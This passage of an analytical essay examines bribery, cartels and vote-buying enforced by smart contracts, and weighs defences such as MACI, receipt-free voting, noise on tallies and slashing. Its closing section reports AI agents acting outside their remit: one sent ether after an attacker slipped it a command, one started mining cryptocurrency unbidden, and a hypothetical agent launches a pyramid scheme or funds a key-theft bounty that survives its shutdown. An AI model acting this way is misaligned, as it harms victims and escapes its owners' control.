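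India has since introduced "leniency plus", which rewards a company already involved in one cartel case for revealing another cartel. Goyal (2024), in *Blockchain vs Leniency Plus*, argues that this is still not enough to deal with cartels that use smart contracts.

US law may treat a cartel contract differently from tacit collusion. Constantine Cannon's *Antitrust Enforcement Needs an Upgrade to Combat Digital Tacit Collusion* explains that prosecutors need more than similar pricing to prove a conspiracy. A contract that locks two firms' deposits to enforce a $10 price is strong evidence of an agreement, but the firms may leave no evidence of one if they only watch each other's sales on a shared ledger.

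No prosecution of a cartel run by smart contract seems to have become public by late 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes European enforcement aimed at traditional price fixing and bid rigging. The Mail & Guardian mentions an American lawsuit, *UnitedCorp v. Bitmain*, as an example of a different kind of blockchain collusion. The lack of prosecutions could mean that such cartels are rare or well hidden. Existing law may still apply to them. Lawyers interviewed in Financier Worldwide's *Competition & antitrust* (2026) say that authorities are determined not to let technology become a safe space for price fixing.

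## Defences, and the condition each one removes

A bribery contract works only if it can check that the seller performed the act, the seller cannot secretly act differently, payment is certain, and nobody can stop the program. Removing any one of these conditions can ruin the deal, but honest contracts often need the same conditions.

### Votes that leave no receipt

Electronic voting systems often publish encrypted ballots so that anyone can check the count. The voter's software mixes a random number into her ballot so that yes votes don't all look identical. If she keeps this number, she can give it to a vote buyer, who encrypts a yes vote with it and checks that the result matches her published ballot. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) describes a system that has this flaw even though it meets a formal definition of ballot secrecy.

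Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra identified the problem in the 1990s and proposed that voting systems should be receipt-free, meaning that a voter comes away with nothing that could prove how she voted. Some systems in use today fail this test. Opposition groups have run parallel elections in Georgia, Russia and Iran with Freedom Tool, which keeps outsiders from linking a vote to a voter. But a voter can recreate the proof that accompanied her vote and show it to someone else, according to *State of Private Voting 2026*, a review by PSE, a group that develops privacy tools for Ethereum.

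A buyer or coercer can also give orders before the vote, such as to abstain or to hand over a voting credential. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026) explains that receipt-freeness protects only against people who passively ask for evidence. Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson defined a stronger property, coercion resistance, which lets a voter disobey such orders without the coercer being able to tell. In their scheme, the voter gives the coercer a fake credential and votes with the real one. The system accepts votes cast with the fake credential but secretly leaves them out of the count.

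### MACI, which lets voters replace their keys in secret

Buterin adapted this idea for blockchains in 2019, in a forum post called *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*, or MACI. The original version works as follows:

1. Each voter registers a public key and puts down a deposit.
2. During the poll, she posts encrypted messages on the blockchain. Each message casts a vote or replaces her key, and she signs it with her current key.
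3. An operator, who alone can decrypt the messages, processes them in order and ignores any signed with an outdated key.
4. The operator publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the count followed the rules without revealing anyone's vote.

Suppose a voter has promised to sell her vote to a supporter of Bob but prefers Alice.

| Time | Her message | Signed with | Does it count? |
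|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Replace key A with key B | Key A | Yes |
| 10:05 | Vote for Bob | Key A | No |
| 10:10 | Vote for Alice | Key B | Yes |

The voter can prove to the buyer that the 10:05 message contains a vote for Bob, but she can't prove that she was still using the same key when she sent it, so the buyer has no reason to pay.

He could ask for the key itself, but then the two of them would race to replace it, and he would win only about half the time. She would also risk her deposit, because anyone with the key can claim it.

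A commenter on the post found a loophole. If a voter's message is the first one after the poll opens, no earlier message can have replaced her key. She votes, then switches to a key that nobody holds, so no later message can change her vote, and the two messages together are a receipt. Buterin suggested that everyone's software could replace their keys as soon as the poll opens, which would make it hard for any particular voter to be first.

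MACI also depends on the operator, who can see every vote and could reveal it to a briber. The zero-knowledge proof prevents the operator from publishing a false result, but the operator can still refuse to publish any result. PSE, which develops MACI, found that the third version still had these weaknesses and didn't support delegation. Posting 89 messages used about 2.8 million units of gas (about 31,500 per message), which is Ethereum's measure of computing work. PSE considers this too expensive on Ethereum itself but fairly cheap on networks built on top of it.

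DAOs have been slow to adopt MACI. According to MACI's *2025 Roadmap*, projects had used it only to divide money among public goods. Interest in that use was declining, so the team turned to DAO governance.

### Totals that reveal individual votes

In token-weighted voting, a vote buyer may not need a receipt. *B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025) showed that the published totals often reveal how members voted, even if the ballots stay secret.

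Suppose yes wins by 900 votes to 500. A member with 600 votes must have voted yes, because she has more votes than the no total. The remaining yes votes add up to 300, so a member with 400 must have voted no.

Exact token balances reveal still more because they can have 18 decimal places, so usually only one combination of voters adds up to the published total. With 45 voters there are about 35 trillion combinations, but a computer can avoid checking them all by splitting the voters into two groups, listing about 13 million partial totals, and looking for pairs that add up to the published total.

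Breckenridge and colleagues propose adding random noise to the vote totals while still naming the correct winner. They tested this on 3,582 past proposals from 30 DAOs. Where at least five voters would have had to switch sides to change the result, the noise made bribery about 4.1 times as expensive on average. It helped much less in DAOs with very large holders, because if one member decides the result alone, the winner reveals her vote.

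Publishing only the winner would protect voters most. A briber would have to base payments on the result alone, which Dal Bó found requires fully compensating a bare majority. But it would also hide the turnout and the margin of victory.

Temporary secrecy is a much weaker defence. Snapshot's shielded voting, which is already in wide use, decrypts the ballots after the poll closes, so a vote-buying contract can wait until then to pay.

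### How an enclave defeats secret ballots

MACI and fake credentials work only if the voter knows something that the buyer doesn't. If an enclave creates her key, she has no such secret:

1. The seller asks a program in an enclave to create a key. The program shows her only the public part.
2. She registers the public key, which looks like any other.
3. The buyer uses remote attestation to check that the program will sign the vote he wants, but no other vote and no replacement of the key.
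4. The program signs and encrypts the vote, and the seller or buyer posts it.
5. The buyer knows that no earlier message can have cancelled the vote, because the program has never signed one. The contract pays the seller.

The deposit doesn't help either, because the program won't sign the message needed to claim it. The MACI post lists this attack among the problems MACI doesn't solve. PSE rates MACI as coercion-resistant but defines coercion resistance as receipt-freeness, so the rating doesn't cover keys held in enclaves.

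Fake credentials fail for the same reason. If the enclave receives the real credential directly at registration, the seller cannot keep it and give the buyer a fake.

Trusted key creation prevents the attack at the first step. If an election office creates the key and gives it to the voter in a private room, she could still copy it into an enclave afterwards, but the buyer could not know whether she had kept a copy. But on most blockchains, anyone can join with a key they created themselves. Hacking Distributed concluded that open voting of this kind would need trusted hardware of its own to prove that each voter had seen her key.

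### Proving that someone knows the whole key

An ordinary cryptographic proof shows that someone can use a key, but an enclave can use a key for them without revealing it. In 2023, Mahimna Kelkar and co-authors proposed a proof of complete knowledge, which shows that someone knows the whole key and so can reveal it or use it however they like.

One version uses an enclave that certifies it has shown the key to its owner. Another uses a Bitcoin mining machine. To see how the second works, let *x* be the secret key and *r* a random number that the prover fixes in advance and keeps secret. For any challenge *c*, she can compute the answer

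*z* = *r* + *cx*

One answer reveals nothing about *x*, but two answers with the same *r* reveal it. If *x* is 7 and *r* is 5, a challenge of 2 gives 19 and a challenge of 3 gives 26. Dividing the difference between the answers by the difference between the challenges gives 7, the key. Real systems use the same arithmetic with much larger numbers.

The prover must find an answer whose hash begins with many zeros, which is possible only by trying one challenge after another. If the hash must begin with 50 binary zeros, this takes about 1.1 quadrillion attempts on average. A mining machine that makes 14 trillion attempts a second would need about 80 seconds, while an enclave on an ordinary processor that makes 50 million a second would need about 260 days. If the enclave sent its answers to a mining machine, the machine's owner could work out the key from any two of them.

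This also means an honest voter can't safely borrow a stranger's mining machine. The cost is one reason the method has remained mostly a research idea. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) proposes a version that might run on standard computers. It makes the prover compute the hashes one after another, which is especially slow for people who have divided a key among themselves and must exchange messages at each step. If the proof takes a billion steps, a computer that does ten million a second would finish in 100 seconds, but a group that needs a millisecond for each step would take more than 11 days.

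A dark DAO built on enclaves doesn't have this delay, because the whole key sits on one processor. D'Antona and colleagues propose another variant that protects better against enclaves by using a lot of memory throughout. This protection may depend on how much memory enclaves can use, and recent servers allow them far more than early ones did.

No DAO seems to have required proofs of complete knowledge by late 2026. PSE judged 12 private voting projects on 26 properties, but not on whether a voter knows her whole key.

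The MACI post suggests a simpler test for people who can meet in person. The voter splits her key into two numbers that add up to it, publishes a public value for each, and puts each number in its own envelope. The examiner opens one envelope and checks the number against its published value. A voter who doesn't know her key can prepare only one envelope correctly, so she has a 50% chance of getting caught. If she repeats the test ten times with new numbers, her chance of passing every time falls to about one in a thousand. But members of an anonymous DAO may be unwilling to meet an examiner.

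These proofs show only that somebody knows the whole key. The voter could have given it to the buyer, who could then pass the hash test himself. Sharing the key would put any coins in the account at risk, so a voter with many coins would be reluctant to do so. But if the key controls nothing except a vote, she risks little by sharing it.

### Freezing the money

Bribers who use stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value such as one dollar, depend on the companies that issue them. Circle and Tether, which issue the two largest, can stop an address from moving their coins. In 2022 Circle blocked addresses linked to Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from, after the US government sanctioned it.

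Freezing the bribe money before the payout leaves the sellers unpaid, and even the possibility of a freeze makes the bribe less attractive. If sellers think there is a 20% chance of a freeze, a promise of $10 is worth $8 to them. Freezing the deposit that backs a threat can also remove the threatener's financial reason to carry out the threat, since he won't get his money back whether he does or not.

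A briber can avoid the risk of an issuer freezing the funds by paying in ether, which has no issuer. The issuer also has to discover the contract before the bribe is paid, which is difficult if the payment takes seconds or the deal is hidden in an enclave. Freezing a contract that many people use can also trap honest users' money.

### Blocking or reversing the contract

Validators can refuse to include a bribery contract's transactions in their blocks, but this works only if almost all of them cooperate. If 90% of block proposers refuse, a transaction still gets through after ten slots on average, or about two minutes. If 99% refuse, it takes about 20 minutes. A long delay can matter if sellers must claim their bribes before a deadline, so a careful briber would give them days to do so.

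A majority of validators could go further and ignore any block that contained the transaction. But they would have to abandon valid blocks, much as PayToAttest pays them to do, and they could coordinate in the same way to suppress any transaction they disliked. This defence also wouldn't work against a dark DAO that runs on private computers, because its vote messages look like everyone else's.

If a contract has already paid, users can adopt a version of the ledger that reverses the payment, as most of Ethereum's users did after the 2016 theft from The DAO. But in 2018 Ethereum's users rejected a proposal to release ether frozen by a wallet bug, even though nobody had a rival claim to it. Intervening can be easier on smaller blockchains. In 2025 validators on Sui froze about $160 million stolen from the exchange Cetus, and a vote then approved its return. But a briber might try to buy that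 kind of vote too.

A reversal also can't recover a bribe paid on another blockchain. But Hacking Distributed considered a split in the ledger the only real way out for users when money controls the votes, because each user can choose which version to follow.

### Escape hatches

An escape hatch is a rule that lets someone pause, change or cancel a contract. A briber has little reason to include one, because it would make his promise to pay less believable. If he could cancel the contract himself, he could keep the money after the vote. A hatch that required both him and the vote seller to agree would not protect the people their deal harms.

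The target can instead build an override into its own contracts. A DAO, for example, could wait a week before carrying out any vote and let a group of guardians cancel harmful decisions. Nobody has to identify the bought votes, and members have time to respond if votes are bought in the final minutes of voting.

Letting guardians cancel proposals may not deter cheap bribes. Suppose a proposal would bring the briber $1 million, and the guardians would cancel it 60% of the time. His expected gain falls to $400,000, so he would no longer pay $500,000 for the votes, but he would still pay $101 for them under Dal Bó's scheme. The guardians are also a smaller group than the voters for someone to bribe or threaten, and they can block honest decisions.

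### Penalties for bribed validators

A blockchain can make bribes more expensive by slashing validators who accept them. Karakostas and colleagues estimated how much this protects against validators signing two conflicting blocks. In the systems they studied, a block needs signatures from two-thirds of the validators. If two conflicting blocks both reach that threshold, at least a third of the validators must have signed both, so the blockchain can identify them and slash at least a third of the stake.

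Validators had deposited $64.6 billion on Ethereum in January 2024, which gives a threshold of about $21.5 billion. If a briber has less than this to spend, there is an equilibrium in which too few validators accept for the attack to succeed. On Tezos, with deposits of $648 million, the threshold was $216 million.

These thresholds don't rule out the bad equilibrium in which every validator expects the others to accept. They also don't apply to acts that the network can't identify or doesn't punish, such as the votes for older blocks that PayToAttest buys.

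Another penalty, called dilution, excludes offenders from newly issued coins. Suppose a validator owns 1 coin out of 100 and the network issues 5 more. If she receives none, her share falls from 1% to about 0.95%. Dilution doesn't require locked deposits, but the new coins also reduce the shares of ordinary holders who don't validate.

### What the law can reach

Courts have more power over people than over smart contracts. In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury couldn't sanction Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts, because nobody could own or control them. In August 2025 a jury convicted one of its developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

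Neither case was about bribery, but they suggest that legal pressure would work best against a company that sells votes publicly, because it has staff and a website and a court can order it to stop. An anonymous briber who pays thousands of people a few cents each is much harder to pursue, and prosecuting the sellers would cost far more than they earned. Legal penalties also come too late to change a vote that has already taken effect, though the threat of them may deter large holders who have made their identities public.

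### Honest arrangements that the defences would block

Secret ballots make delegates less accountable. If a delegate's votes are private, she can publicly promise to oppose a proposal and then vote for it. PSE suggests keeping ordinary members' votes private and delegates' votes public. But delegates often control most of the voting power, so this leaves the most valuable votes easy to buy.

Secrecy can also remove the warning that protects against a sudden attack. PSE cites a 2024 proposal at the lending service Compound, which members urged one another to vote against because they considered it an attack. It regards this as an unusual case that doesn't outweigh the benefits of privacy. But delegates on Arbitrum also relied on public information to defeat blockful, so warnings may matter more often than PSE suggests, at least while a few large holders can still change the result of a vote.

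Requiring proofs of complete knowledge can also exclude voters who have a legitimate reason not to know their whole key. Five friends might put their savings in an account whose key none of them knows, so that nobody can run off with the money, and a company might divide a key among its directors for the same reason. The enclave wallet that Austgen and colleagues built can serve such groups as well as vote sellers. If a DAO accepted votes only from people who knew their whole key, the friends and the company would have to give up either their safeguard or their votes.

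The DAO could let voters who can't pass the test delegate their votes to someone who can. But a vote seller could then delegate to the buyer, who would pass because he knows his own key. LobbyFi already obtains its votes through ordinary delegation, so testing voters' keys would not exclude it.

Banning delegation would close this route, but it would leave many votes unused and give large holders more influence. Austgen and colleagues describe a DAO in which half the tokens go unused and the small holders who vote favour a proposal by two to one, yet large holders with 12.6% of all tokens can defeat it.

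Mutual commitments also need visible actions and reliable payments. Under Gudmundsson and Hougaard's matching rule, each player's contract has to read the others' contributions, so players could not match contributions that were secret. If an outsider could freeze the deposits, each player would have less reason to trust the others' promises. A DAO can limit the damage to mutual commitments by hiding votes but leaving contributions public.

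## Whether enforcement favours cooperative deals over harmful ones

Defences against bribery contracts tend to get in the way of honest contracts too, because both need visible acts and certain payment. So does machine enforcement help people cooperate more than it helps them do harm? The argument that it helps both equally has four steps:

1. A smart contract can enforce any terms it can verify, whoever gains or loses by them.
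2. People who can make binding commitments can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them at least as much as the others could hold them down to.
3. Those outcomes include fair bargains, lopsided ones, and bargains that harm people who never signed.
4. Nothing in the enforcement itself favours the good outcomes.

The same program can serve as a roofer's contract or a bribe, which illustrates the point about verifiable terms. Game theorists have proved versions of the claim about what commitments can sustain. The argument's last step is the doubtful one, because people choose which contracts to sign and may find some kinds easier to agree on than others.

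### Programs that read each other

Suppose A and B play this prisoner's dilemma once. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so without commitments they get 1 each.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a program that determines their move. Because a computer can compare the programs' text as well as run them, each player can submit the instruction "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect."

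If both players submit this program, both cooperate and get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

The same design can sustain many other outcomes if the players replace "cooperate" with another plan and "defect" with the harshest punishment available. The plan must give each player at least their threat point, which is the most a player can get when everyone else tries to keep that player's payoff down. The threat point in this dilemma is 1, because a player who defects always gets at least 1, and the other player can hold them to 1 by defecting too. With more than two players, all the others punish anyone whose program differs.

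Cooperation that depends on an exact match is fragile, since two programs that differ only by a space would defect against each other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a more robust program that simulates its opponent. But *Characterising simulation-based program equilibria* shows that such programs can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's exact-match programs can, unless they share a source of randomness. Exact matching is less of a problem on a blockchain, where one party can publish a text and the other can sign the same text.

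### Fair and lopsided deals from the same machinery

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved a more complete result for two players in *A commitment folk theorem*. With a rich enough choice of commitments, the players can sustain any average payoffs the game allows, provided each gets at least their threat point. Either player can still decline to commit and play the game in the ordinary way.

The method uses a lottery that neither player can rig. Suppose B wants both players to cooperate one time in three, and A to cooperate while B defects the rest of the time. A's average payoff is then 3 × 1/3 + 0 × 2/3 = 1, and B's is 3 × 1/3 + 5 × 2/3, or about 4.33.

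Each player submits a plan and a secret number between 0 and 1. If the plans match, the program adds the numbers and keeps only the fractional part. If A picks 0.62 and B picks 0.85, the sum is 1.47 and the result is 0.47, which is more than 1/3, so A cooperates and B defects. As long as one player picks at random, the other can't change the odds. If the plans differ, both programs defect.

A gets 1 on average by accepting and at most 1 by refusing, so she can't gain by refusing. If both cooperated 35% of the time instead, she would get 1.05 and B 4.30, so she would gain by accepting. The same mechanism also has an equilibrium in which both submit the plan "always cooperate" and get 3 each, and one in which neither commits and each gets 1. Kalai and colleagues note that with so many equilibria the players need to coordinate, perhaps by talking first. But talking may favour whoever bargains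 harder, and a player who can commit first may be able to insist on the lopsided plan.

B's program could run this lottery alone, because only B's action varies. A shared lottery matters when both actions have to change together. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, two people can each fight or give way. They get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Two people who toss separate coins with the same odds sometimes both fight or both give way, so they can average at most about 3.1 each. With a shared coin that picks one fighter, they average 5 each.

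On a public ledger, the second player could read the first player's number before choosing. To prevent this, Kalai and colleagues suggest that each player hide the choice by publishing a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, and later reveal which. A smart contract would also need a deposit. In the lopsided plan, if B reveals first and A sees that she has lost, she could refuse to reveal and force both to defect, which would give her 1 instead of 0. If refusing meant forfeiting a deposit of more than 1, she would do better to reveal.

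Neither player in this dilemma can end up with less than the 1 they would have had without commitments, but that depends on this game's payoffs and isn't true in general. In the coin game, the owner would keep a coin worth 1 if nobody could commit, but with commitments her threat point is 0.

People outside the game have no protection. Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that when shops promise to match any competitor's price, charging the monopoly price becomes a dominant strategy for every shop. The promise sustains cooperation among the shops at their customers' expense.

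### Will people bargain their way to a good result?

An optimist can reply that a bad outcome wastes money, so someone should be willing to pay to avoid it. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if everyone's rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will agree on the outcome with the largest total gain and divide that gain. In the dilemma, that outcome is mutual cooperation, which is worth 6 in total.

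*Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018) supports part of this reply. It proves that some set of rules for making commitments can always achieve Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. But the lopsided plan is also Pareto efficient, because any change that gave A more than 1 would leave B with less than 4.33.

The reply also assumes that people know what a deal is worth to each other. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* partly removes this assumption. It gives conditions under which players can reach an efficient result by using programs that reveal private information only if the other side's program meets certain terms.

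*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) found that bargaining can fail even when everyone has full information and contracts cost nothing. In its model, each player first makes binding promises to pay the others, depending on what happens in the game, and then they play. In the dilemma above, A and B could each promise the other 2 for cooperating. Neither would then gain by defecting, and both could cooperate and get 3.

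But A can do better with a different promise. Suppose B still offers her 2 for cooperating, and she promises to pay him 1.1 for each player who cooperates, including herself.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2.8, 3.2 | 0.9, 4.1 |
| A defects | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

A has committed herself to defecting by making her own cooperation expensive. B's best response is to cooperate, for a payoff of 1.1. A gets 3.9 instead of 3, and the total payoff falls from 6 to 5.

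B could do the same to A. Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as the most that player could secure if nobody else could make promises. They proved that two players can sustain an outcome only if it gives each of them at least their solo payoff. Here each solo payoff is 4, so the players would need a combined payoff of 8, which no outcome of the game provides. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator were 4 instead of 5, each solo payoff would be 3 and the players could sustain mutual cooperation.

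These promises depend on what people do, but not on what others have promised. Jackson and Wilkie left promises that depend on other promises for later work. Smart contracts can in principle include such promises, and this would make an outcome of 3 each possible again, along with the lopsided outcomes.

Adding a third person also helps cooperation. Suppose A promises to pay B 20 if A defects. B can cancel the effect by promising to pay the 20 back. If A also promises 20 to the third person, B would have to offer A 40 to cancel both promises, but would receive only 20. The third person can also hold deposits, as a smart contract does.

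When three or more players can make binding promises, they can sustain any outcome that leaves everyone at least as well off as some equilibrium of the original game. But Jackson and Wilkie proved that every original equilibrium also survives, however bad, so binding promises don't rule out bad outcomes.

Outsiders sometimes benefit when the bargaining fails. Jackson and Wilkie found that two firms can use binding promises to sustain the monopoly price if they compete on price, but not if they compete by choosing how much to produce. In the second case, suppose production is free and the price is 10 minus total output. A monopoly would earn 25, but each firm's solo payoff is at least 20, so no split of the 25 satisfies both, and customers keep the lower price.

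### When each deal makes the next one cheaper

*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) studies one party who makes contracts with many others, where each contract also affects people who haven't signed it. The result is efficient for the group if people who refuse to sign are unaffected by the others' contracts. If those contracts hurt people who refuse, the group signs too many of them.

Suppose a company offers to pay each of three neighbours to let it dump a truckload of waste on her land. Each load earns the company $400 and costs every neighbour $200, wherever it lands. A neighbour who expects the other two to accept can prevent only her own load, so she accepts any payment over $200. The company dumps three loads, earns $1,200 and pays out about $600, so it gains about $600. Each neighbour receives about $200 and suffers $600 of damage, so together they lose about $1,200.

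All four people have signed a contract voluntarily, and as a group they are $600 worse off. Segal gives vote trading as an example of the same problem.

A company that can make each contract depend on the others can avoid the waste, but the neighbours may not benefit. Suppose it offers to dump nothing if each neighbour pays just under $400, but if one refuses, the other two must take a load each. The refuser would suffer $400 of damage, so all three pay. Nobody dumps any waste, and the company collects nearly $1,200, which leaves the neighbours about as badly off as before. In Segal's general result, the party who writes the contracts chooses an efficient outcome and threatens anyone who refuses with the "harshest possible punishment", so an efficient outcome can result from extortion.

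### A project that harms a third person

In the waste example, everyone affected at least receives an offer. Suppose instead that a project would leave A and B better off by 2 each and C worse off by 6. Neither A nor B will start without a guarantee that the other will finish, so the project doesn't go ahead without a contract.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
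| A and B sign, and the project goes ahead | 2 | 2 | −6 | −2 |
| All three sign, and C pays A and B to stop | 2.5 | 2.5 | −5 | 0 |

If only A and B sign a contract, the project goes ahead. If C signs too, the three can agree to stop it, because C would rather pay 5 than lose 6, and A and B would rather take 2.5 each than earn 2. Coase would expect this bargain, and it prevents the waste, but C is still 5 worse off than if A and B had been unable to make a contract.

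If C had a right to block the project, A and B would have to offer C at least 6 for permission. They would gain only 4, so the project would not go ahead and C would pay nothing. Bargaining stops the project either way, but without the right, C has to pay A and B to drop it. A and B need not respect C's right in their smart contract unless someone can enforce that right against them.

Now suppose the project costs A and B 0.5 each instead of earning them 2. They would not carry it out on their own. They sign a contract that binds them to proceed unless C pays, and each puts down a deposit of slightly more than 0.5, which they lose if they back out. C again pays each of them 2.5, and the final payoffs are the same as in the bottom row of the table.

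This is extortion, although the payments match those of the earlier bargain. The two cases differ in what A and B would do if C refused and they were free to stop. The purpose of the deposits can help distinguish them. In the profitable version, A and B use deposits to hold each other to the plan, whereas in the extortion version they lose their deposits if they stop to avoid a loss. None of the papers discussed here proposes this as a test, and a careful extortionist could disguise the extortion by inventing a benefit from the project.

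### Why harmful deals may gain more

The contract between A and B needs two signatures, and the one that stops the project needs three. The gap is much wider when the victims are a DAO's thousands of members. Suppose an agreement takes effect only if everyone accepts, and one acceptance in 1,000 is lost. With three signatories, the agreement takes effect 99.7% of the time. With 10,000, it takes effect about once in 22,000 attempts.

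Segal proved that small failures of this kind can defeat even the best-designed contract in a large group, because each member comes to act as if her own choice doesn't affect the outcome. An agreement could require only 95% of the members to pay, but then each would prefer to be among the 5% who don't. A vote buyer has less of a problem because he needs only a majority and can buy a few spare votes.

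A harmful deal also doesn't need its victims' consent, or even their knowledge. To buy off A and B, C has to find out about the project in time and have at least 4 to offer. If C has only 3, the project goes ahead even though it destroys more value than it creates.

Smart contracts also help unlawful deals more than lawful ones because courts already enforce lawful contracts. Suppose a deal earns each side $100 if both keep their word and costs a cheated party $50. If courts make a lawful deal 95% reliable, it is worth $92.50 on average to each side. An unlawful deal that is only 30% reliable is worth −$5, so nobody makes it. A smart contract that makes both deals 99% reliable raises the value of each to $98.50. The lawful deal gains $6, while the unlawful one becomes worth making.

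This argument is an inference from how courts work, but courts are often less useful than it implies. A designer in Kenya whose client in Canada owes her $40 has a lawful claim but no practical way to enforce it. Smart contracts can help a deal like hers as much as they help a bribe. They therefore favour harmful deals mainly among people who already have good access to courts.

### Why harmful deals may gain less

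In *Coordination, Good and Bad*, Buterin (2020) argues that cooperation within a group can make the world worse when it harms people outside the group. But he lists four barriers that make harmful cooperation harder than the harmless kind. People may refuse on moral grounds, the conspirators may fail to agree on how to share the gains, one of them may report the others, and the victims may organise a response. He noted that Ethereum's miners, who then ran the network, could easily agree to raise the limit on computation in each block but would find it harder to agree to attack the network.

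Smart contracts weaken some of these barriers more than others, a distinction Buterin doesn't draw. An open offer with a fixed price leaves little to negotiate. PayToAttest, for example, would let a briber recruit validators who never speak to one another. Small anonymous payments may also weaken moral objections, because each person's part in the harm seems tiny. But a contract can't easily detect and fine a member who anonymously tips off a journalist, and it can't stop the victims from organising.

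Buterin gives the blockchain Steem as an example of an organised response. After a hostile takeover, its users started a copy called Hive and deleted most of the coins used to vote for the takeover, so the attackers lost money on the new chain. The users had to agree on a single response and persuade others to follow it, which is much easier after a visible takeover than after thousands of hidden bribes.

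Harmful pacts need secrecy partly to keep others from responding to them. Secrecy makes it harder to recruit people and to show them that the money exists, while an honest group can advertise for members. Dark DAOs try to provide both secrecy and proof of payment, but they depend on hardware whose protections researchers have repeatedly broken.

Harmful coalitions can also break up because the victims make better offers. Suppose any two of three people can seize $300 and divide it. If A and B agree to take $150 each, C can offer A $200 to switch sides, leaving $100 for C. B can then offer C more than $100, and so on. Buterin uses a game of this kind to explain why political settlements may never be final.

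Binding contracts can end this cycle, for better or worse. Suppose A and B each lock up a deposit that they lose if they desert the other. If the deposit is $100, C would have to offer A more than $250 to switch sides. If it is $150, C would have to offer more than the whole $300, so the pact against C holds.

All three could instead bind themselves to an equal split of $100 each. If two of them broke away, they would share $300 instead of $200, a gain of $100 between them. Deposits of just over $50 each would remove that gain. The fair agreement needs much smaller deposits than the pact against C, because everyone who could make a rival offer already has a share to lose. But all three must sign it before any two sign a pact against the third. This calculation extends Buterin's example and isn't in his essay.

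Enforcement probably favours harmful deals when a few people can act quickly against a large, scattered group, as in a DAO vote with low turnout. It favours cooperative deals more when the people affected are few, know about the plan and can still respond.

### Limiting who can commit to what

If enforcement doesn't favour good deals by itself, people could try to limit which commitments are possible. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a designer might offer only commitments that lead to efficient or fair outcomes. This could work inside a single auction or voting system, but on an open blockchain, anyone who dislikes the designer's choice can write another contract.

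Segal found that weaker commitment sometimes leaves the whole group better off. Suppose a dominant seller pays buyers to promise not to deal with a new rival. If the offers are public, each signature makes the rival less likely to enter the market, so the remaining buyers have less reason to hold out and will accept a smaller payment. If each buyer sees only their own offer, the seller can't lower the others' expectations and has less reason to sign up so many. Segal concluded that legal limits on the seller's commitments would help in such cases, but a public smart contract would give the seller this kind of commitment.

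Such limits have to target the agreement because the act may look innocent. In Buterin's example, three independent sellers might charge between $5 and $10 for a product, while a cartel might charge between $8 and $13, so a price of $8.75 could come from either. Banning prices above $8 would punish honest sellers with high costs, but banning agreements to raise prices would not. However, if the sellers run their agreement inside an enclave, the price may be the only evidence an investigator has.

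## AI agents as parties to enforced deals

Many of the bribes described so far are too small or expire too quickly for people to bother with. A PayToAttest bribe may be worth three cents, and a validator has about eight seconds to accept it. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks for its user, could consider such offers all day at almost no cost. Agents can also make offers, and people have begun giving them the money to do so.

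### Agents with wallets

Coinbase's AgentKit gives an agent a wallet and lets it deploy its own smart contracts. The x402 payment standard lets websites charge agents in stablecoins. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, would let agents register so that strangers have some basis for trusting them. Developers can also run agents inside enclaves on the network of Oasis, whose Sapphire blockchain hosted the dark DAO prototype.

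In the 2026 revision of their position paper, Marino and Juels report that people already use such agents to trade, bet on prediction markets and take part in DAOs. The best-known agent, Terminal of Truths, promoted a joke token in its wallet and pushed its value above $1 million.

Some agents have handled money badly. One called Lobstar Wilde mistakenly sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. Another, AIxbt, sent about $100,000 in ether after an attacker slipped it a command. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had started mining cryptocurrency without being told to. None of these cases involved a bribe, a threat or a cartel.

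### Autonomy, anonymity and automaticity

Marino and Juels argue that blockchains give AI agents three new ways to cause harm. In their main example, an owner tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme.

They call the first problem autonomy. No bank can freeze the agent's account, and nobody can delete the contract, which may keep attracting victims after the agent has stopped. The second is anonymity. The account has no name on it, so investigators may be unable to find the agent or even tell that an agent was responsible.

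The third problem, automaticity, matters most for bribery. A contract that guarantees payment lets an AI agent recruit helpers who don't trust it. An agent needs this guarantee even more than a human briber does, because nobody can sue it, it may have no reputation, and its owner could switch it off before it pays.

Suppose an AI agent wants someone to steal a cryptographic key, and a thief would do the job for $1,000. If the thief sees only a 30% chance that an anonymous client will pay, the agent has to promise him more than $3,333. If the money is in a smart contract that pays on proof of the right key, a little over $1,000 is enough.

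A thief can work for an AI agent without knowing that his client is a program, and an honest company that rents out computing power might supply a harmful agent without realising it. If an agent funds a bounty and its owner then shuts the agent down, the contract will still pay whoever meets the conditions.

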